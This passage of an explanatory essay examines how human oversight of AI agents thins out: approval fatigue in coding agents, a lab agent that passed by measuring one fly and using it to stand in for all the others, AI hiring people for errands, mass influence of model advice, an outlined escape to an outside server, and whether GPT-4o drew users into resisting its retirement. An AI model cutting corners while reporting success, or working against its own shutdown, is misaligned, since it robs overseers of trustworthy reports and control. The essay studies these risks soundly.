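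By then, software had been able to replace the human go-between for nearly two years. On 30 March 2023, 15 days after Fall began HustleGPT, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT. Its user typed in a name and a role for the AI and up to five goals. The program then asked GPT-4 for a command, such as a web search, ran it, added the result to the prompt and asked for the next one. By default, it waited for the user to type "y" before running each command. The user could also approve a batch in advance or choose a continuous mode that ran every command without approval. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, but nobody had to copy and paste text to keep it running.

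Later coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, work on the same principle with much better models. The table compares who does each job. "Auto mode" is a setting in which software approves the agent's actions.

| Job | Vibe coding | Auto-GPT, ordinary mode | Claude Code, asking permission | Claude Code, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Word the questions | Person | Program | Person, then agent | Person, then agent |
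| Choose among answers | AI | AI | Person for most plans, AI for most details | The same |
| Check | Person sees whether the app works | Person may read each command | Person may read commands and code | Person may read the code |
| Authorise | Person, always yes | Person | Person, nearly always yes | Software, with rare exceptions |
| Carry out | Editor | Program | Agent | Agent |
| Observe and report | Person pastes errors | Program | Agent, with corrections | Agent, with corrections |
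| Keep the record | Editor and chat | Program | Agent and project files | Agent and project files |
| Stop | Person | Person | Either | Either |

One advantage of a scaffold over a human operator is that other people can read its code, so they can assess it in a way they could not have assessed Fall's obedience. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from that code, without running the agent on a task.

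But a scaffold can also leave things out of its reports, as Fall did. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put six models through four safety tests, directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, in 60,112 scored trials. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average results. The third split each question into parts for several copies of the model, usually dropping the list of possible answers, and measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points. On a test of flattery, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with this scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras attributes much of the effect to the changed form of the question and doesn't conclude that the models became more dangerous. The result is still awkward for anyone who tests a model by itself and then deploys it in a loop.

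### How much people still decide

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people share this work with AI, all from its own products and mostly based on Claude's judgments. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average.

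The more a person seemed to know about the task, the more work they handed over to the AI. An instruction from a novice typically led to five actions, and one from an expert to twelve. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge also reached a confirmed success about twice as often as novices' sessions. So a person who does less of the work isn't necessarily paying less attention, since an expert can say in one sentence what would take a novice several attempts.

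Experience with the tool has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

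That is plausible, but longer turns would produce some of the same pattern. If an experienced user's turns contained twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than the beginner's 5%. People also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

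Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, even when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust contributed as well as the models' growing ability. In its data from other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are also the hardest to follow. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

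At Google, people still seem to be doing a good deal. The contents page of the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists findings that its AI research has not accelerated significantly overall and that people remain involved even where AI has taken over components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, while the other 12% or so went through without such help. "Steer" could cover anything from designing the change to typing one sentence, so the 88% figure doesn't show how much of each change was the person's work.

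### Ninety-seven yeses in a hundred

Of the operator's jobs, authorising is the one coding agents have most clearly weakened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and used the term "approval fatigue" for how people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

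A 97% approval rate could be sensible if 97% of the requests were harmless, and most probably were. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session's requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5%. Anthropic's software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

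People refused only six commands that the software would have allowed. If both had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, so adding the person would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a small example of Gwern's argument, because the person would have delayed every request for a gain of 0.6 of a percentage point.

The testers had less at stake than a programmer working on a real project, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted people to use. But many ordinary users were already choosing not to approve each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. From 14 August Anthropic made approval by software the default for new sessions on its individual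 and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The same users who accepted 97% of permission requests rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They could compare a plan with what they wanted, but a request to run one command out of two hundred gave them very little to compare. They still said no when they could judge what Claude proposed, which is an argument for asking them fewer and better questions.

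### What supervision takes

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) explain why a request for approval is so often useless. To supervise an agent, a person needs to know enough about what it can do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they studied, builders mostly supplied the chance to intervene, and sometimes control. A pause button is easy to add, but people can't tell when to press it if they don't know what the agent can do or can't see what it is doing.

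Seeing everything isn't enough either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two cities where American presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Checking the two-name answer against that log would take about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

Their own fieldwork was in a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures were accurate enough to pass, but when the researchers checked its method, they found that it had measured one fly and used it to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. Anyone who checked only the numbers would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next group of flies.

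The lead researcher had a better way of checking a different task, identifying when a fly's feet were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier. He learned more from a glance at this graph than he would have from a full log. But the check required someone who knew how flies walk, and even he could miss an error that shifted every label by a single video frame.

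Passi and Singh also warn that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people become complacent. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility, and to give supervisors the time, training and authority to act on what they find. Otherwise the user becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed when an automated system fails even though they had little control over it.

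### A doctor's part, reduced on schedule

In the coding tools, supervision thinned as users got tired or more confident, and then a company changed a default. Utah has planned the reduction in advance. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The doctor's part shrinks in stages:

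| Patients | What the doctor does | What the doctor can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | A bad prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Further harm to that patient |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Repeats of a mistake that turns up in the sample |

If the first stage produced no serious mistakes, the same arithmetic as for an oracle with 300 clean answers would suggest a serious-mistake rate below about 3%. A clean run of 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6%. Both inferences assume that the doctor notices the mistakes, and the coding testers' example suggests that people may miss them after 50 approvals in a row.

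The weekly sample is much less effective at detecting new problems. Suppose the AI later starts making mistakes with one patient in 200, and the doctor looks at 20 cases a week. The chance of seeing a mistake in a given week is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%, so finding the first would take around ten weeks on average. That schedule may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be hard to defend for a drug that can kill. Utah's short list of treatments probably does as much for safety as the doctor does.

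The pilot complicates the idea that law will keep people involved, because here the regulator is arranging for the doctor to withdraw. But the regulator has also fixed the order in which the jobs go and kept a person checking at the end, which is more than competition alone would have done.

### When software does the hiring

Software often can't carry out instructions in the physical world, so some AI systems now pay people to do it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. When the shelves needed filling, it asked staff at Andon Labs, the start-up later behind the Stockholm café, who did the work for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. At one point Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and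 a red tie, and employees pointed out that it couldn't.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, turned this into a marketplace. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and AI agents can search the listings and hire them for errands such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. Somebody still started the agent, and it may be serving that person's goal. But whoever does the errand has never met the person who started the agent and may not know the goal.

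Fall had at least set the goal himself and could see the whole plan, and HustleGPT stopped when he did. A hired worker sees only one step and may not be able to tell from the request whether the photograph is for an estate agent or a burglar.

Nor does one refusal stop the plan. Suppose that a task looks suspicious enough for nine workers in ten to turn it down, and that the agent goes on asking. After 20 requests, the chance that somebody has accepted is

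1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

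## Many people acting on one system's advice

A popular model can have a large effect without getting anyone to do anything unusual. Its users only have to ask similar questions and get answers that lean the same way, and they don't need to meet or agree on a plan. An agent that hires people for errands, by contrast, has to find someone willing to do each one.

According to surveys and usage data cited by Luettgau and colleagues, up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. Suppose that a model has a billion users, that 20% of them ask for such advice, and, for simplicity, that they all ask whether to leave their jobs. If the model's encouraging tone raises the share who resign from 5% to 6%, the number of extra resignations is

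1,000,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 2,000,000.

A careers adviser with 100 clients and the same lean would cause one extra resignation. The two million would have no way of knowing that the model had changed their decision, since most people who resigned would have done so anyway. A researcher would need about 8,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a change from 5% to 6%. That is about seven times as many people as took part in the British advice trial.

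### A thousand drivers and two roads

Whether a movement like this involves an agent depends on what the advice responds to. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads into a town. The back road always takes 25 minutes. The main road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Out of habit, 500 drivers use each road, so the main road takes 20 minutes.

A route-finding app shows ten of the back-road drivers that the main road is quicker. They each save nearly five minutes, and nobody else notices a difference. This is *common advice*, in which several people get the same answer. If all 500 back-road drivers then install the app and follow it, the main road takes 30 minutes, longer than the road they left. The jam is a *side effect*, a result that nobody asked for. If the developers let the app count the cars, it can give *adjusted advice*, which takes the jam into account.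 The result then depends on what the app is designed to improve.

| How drivers choose | Cars on the main road | Main road | Back road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By habit | 500 | 20 min | 25 min | 22.5 min |
| Everyone follows the original advice | 1,000 | 30 min | Empty | 30 min |
| The app finds each driver's quickest road | 750 | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| The app minimises the average trip | 375 | 17.5 min | 25 min | 22.2 min |

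Only adjusted advice can count as agency, and some of it does not. Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An app that ignores the traffic it causes fails this test, because it would give the same answer if the town widened the main road and the jam never formed. An app that finds each driver's quickest road does respond to the jam, but it would respond in the same way if the cars had come from a football match, because it considers only how busy the road is and not whether its own advice made it busy.

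An app that minimises the average trip time chooses its advice based on what all the drivers together will do. It needs 625 people to accept a trip 7.5 minutes longer than other drivers get. It therefore has a goal that none of them gave it and a reason not to mention the quicker road. The agency may still belong more to the company than to the software. Engineers who test several versions of an app and keep the one that clears the roads fastest are choosing by the effect on traffic as a whole, even if each version is a simple route-finder.

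Each driver can refuse the advice, but only for their own car. A driver who leaves the jam shortens everyone else's trip by 1.2 seconds.

### Measuring a platform's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can change its users' behaviour through its system's outputs. The idea builds on performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. Let *z*(*u*) be what user *u* does now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) what the same user would do if the company made the change *f* to its system. The company's *performative power* is

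*P* = max over *f* of (1/*N*) × Σᵤ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))],

where *N* is the number of users and dist measures how far apart two behaviours are. In words, it is the average change in behaviour under whichever available change to the system would move people most.

For the commuters, dist could be 1 if a driver switches roads and 0 otherwise. If the most disruptive advice the app could give would make 300 of the 1,000 drivers switch, *P* is 0.3. In the resignation example, the encouraging tone changed what two million of a billion users did, so the company's power is at least 0.002. It could be higher, because some other change might have affected more people.

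An investigator can estimate a company's performative power, *P*, without knowing what the company wants or how its market works. *P* measures how much the company could move people, but not whether they would all move the same way. If 150 drivers switched to the main road and 150 switched away from it, *P* would also be 0.3, and the traffic would be the same as before.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning what people like from steering them. A platform can steer viewers, for example, by rewarding video creators for consistency, which makes their audiences easier to predict. They prove that steering can improve on ordinary learning by at most a fixed multiple of *P*, so a company with little power over its users has little reason to try it.

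They also show that personalisation increases this power. A single rule pushes some people less than they would tolerate, but rules tailored to each person can push everyone to their limit. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, and in the British trial people followed advice slightly more often when the model had their personal details.

### Route-finding apps in three cities

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trip patterns from GPS records and got routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate human choices.

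When everyone followed an app, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome, depending on the app. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied more. In heavy traffic, the apps reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the reduction often shrank as more joined. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40% of drivers used it. With enough users, emissions rose above the level with no app, by 2.2% with Google Maps and 9.1% with Bing Maps. In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by 19–22% when everybody used them.

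Cornacchia and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. The apps sent drivers in Milan to large roads that had been fairly quiet, and drivers in Rome to large roads that were already busy. TomTom's eco-routing is meant to save fuel, but it followed much the same pattern as the other services, and a route that saves fuel for one car may not save any when thousands take it.

The simulation also allows a rough estimate of performative power. On average, the apps' routes shared about 57% of their length with the fastest routes the simulator found on its own. If dist is the share of a route that changes, switching on an app that everyone obeyed would give a performative power of about 0.43. Real drivers don't always obey, so the true figure is probably lower.

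In terms of the two roads, this crowding was a side effect. Cornacchia and colleagues asked for routes on future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and couldn't react to jams that their own advice had caused. The researchers expect that live apps, which can react, would make the crowding worse, but they did not test this.

Which roads gain traffic also depends on the place. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a simulation in which apps moved drivers off freeways and onto streets that had traffic lights and were not designed for so many cars. In the Italian cities, traffic moved towards highways and other main roads.

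### Whether differences cancel the effect

Much of a model's influence will probably cancel out, partly because its users want different things. If the same model advises the buyer and the seller of a house and makes both bolder, the price may hardly change. Widely followed advice also changes the conditions it was based on. When too many students enter one field, pay there falls, and later advice should reflect that.

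Rival models can help by making different mistakes. Suppose a million people ask a question that any model gets wrong 5% of the time. If their answers come from many independent sources, about 50,000 people get a wrong answer, give or take a few hundred. If they all get the same answer from one model, there is a 95% chance that nobody is wrong and a 5% chance that everyone is. The average is 50,000 in both cases, but a million people making the same mistake on the same day could ruin a bank.

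Competition also limits each company's power. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, even two companies with interchangeable services have no performative power, because users leave whichever one demands more of them. But this result only covers what one company could change by acting alone. If both companies' systems already give the same advice, users will still act alike, even if neither company can change what they do. Hardt and colleagues note that companies that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Similar training data could have some of the same effect without any agreement.

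Cornacchia and colleagues doubt that competition between route-finding apps would spread traffic out, because routes from the different services overlapped by 68–97%, and mixing the services in the simulation gave much the same results as using only one.

For language models, the best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave a large set of models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. On average, a model's answers to the same request had a mean similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

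Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that these scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original data passed that mark two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained. In a new test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt produced more variety.

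Neither team collected answers from people, who have also long compared time to a river. Metaphors and mottos also aren't advice. Trabelsi and colleagues collected lists of top careers and investments, which are closer to advice, and found that 11 models from different developers all strongly tended to recommend AI.

Similar choices can do damage even when people make them independently. In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer lost heavily within a few days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that the funds had separately arrived at similar holdings, so when one sold in a hurry, prices fell, and the others lost money and sold too.

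Language models may be less likely than people to herd by copying others. In a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had models take part in a classic trading experiment, in which each trader gets a separate piece of private information and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own information than people do, and followed the crowd less. But investors who all consult one model would get much the same analysis rather than separate information, so they could all make the same trade without copying each other.

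### Harms that need a plan and harms that don't

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor would be safe partly because of the number of people involved. To cause a very large harm, the Predictor would typically have to rate many dangerous steps as safe, across many queries or many users. Its false answers would also have to be consistent with one another and with any cover story, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

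The argument is strongest for plans in which different people must take different steps that fit together. Suppose the harm is that a copy of the model escapes to an outside server. One person might have to rent the server, another to move a file and a third to ignore an alarm. A mistake that makes renting servers look harmless wouldn't make ignoring the alarm look harmless, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated mistakes led to all three steps.

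A bank run or a glut of graduates requires many people to do the same thing, and one repeated mistake is enough to cause that. If a model overstates the pay in one field by 10%, it nudges every student who asks toward that field. Sometimes correct advice has the same effect. The main road was quicker when the commuters' app recommended it.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover honest mistakes. It also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it offers no protection if the data would mislead that reasoner too. So their claim about planned harm can be true even if a perfectly disinterested Predictor contributes to a bank run.

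Their guardrail would also have trouble when many people follow one system's advice, because it checks each answer separately. Telling one more driver to take the main road adds only 1.2 seconds to each of the other trips there, so each answer would pass, even though together they would cause a jam.

Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting the total effect by dividing a fixed risk budget among a system's answers. This is sensible for a few hundred answers, but with a hundred million, each answer's share would probably be far smaller than the error in the Predictor's estimate of its risk. It might be easier to monitor the total directly, for example by counting how many people the system has sent down each road. Whoever did the monitoring would then have to decide which totals were acceptable, and would be choosing advice for its effect on the crowd.

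### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Bengio and colleagues' list of harms includes a system making itself harder for people to shut down. In August 2025, users of GPT-4o made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw the model, though they acted openly and for their own reasons.

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 and most users lost access. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users.

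Some GPT-4o supporters have not given up on the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that a supporter called BlueBeba posted on 7 October. The proposal asks OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but not its training data or methods. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

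When users oppose a model's retirement, it looks from outside as if the model is recruiting them to save it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its retirement. That is a reasonable safety concern whether or not the model has any aim, because a company may need to withdraw a model that people love. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

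The users' own reasons are enough to explain the campaign. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Posts about losing the freedom to choose a model were linked to protests about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show the views of committed campaigners rather than those of most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts up to March 2026, and found that people also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the revolt partly to the new model's colder personality.

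Customers have saved products that had no goals of their own, as when a public outcry led Coca-Cola to bring back its original recipe in 1985. Unlike a drink, GPT-4o talked to its defenders, but the warmth that developers trained into it to please users could have won their loyalty even if the model wasn't trying to survive.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* makes a similar point about stranger cases, in which users help spread a persona, a character that a model has adopted in conversation. The post compares these personas to biological parasites, which depend on a host and harm it, usually without intending to. According to the post, GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases its author had come across, but other models could keep the personas going, so it treats the persona as the agent and the model mostly as the material it runs on. The author happened to find these cases, so they don't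 show how common the pattern is. A persona can also spread because people enjoy it, as a catchy tune does, without choosing anything.

Selection of this kind can still have lasting results. OpenAI says feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more ways to adjust how warm the model sounds. Some of GPT-4o's manner may therefore have carried over into these later models. OpenAI saw the total effect of the users' protests and decided how to respond, so if there was agency beyond the users' own, it was most clearly the company's.

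Evidence that GPT-4o had an aim would have to come from its conversations, because the campaigners' posts record what users wanted, not what the model had said to them. Researchers could give a surviving version of the model many similar conversations with simulated users. Half the users would mention that OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, and the other half that it was about to retire a different model. Some users, such as journalists or OpenAI employees, would be in a position to influence the decision. If GPT-4o was equally warm to everyone, the campaign was probably a side effect of a likeable product. If it became warmer or encouraged protest mainly when its own retirement was planned and the user could influence the decision, the campaign would be much harder to explain without an aim in the model.
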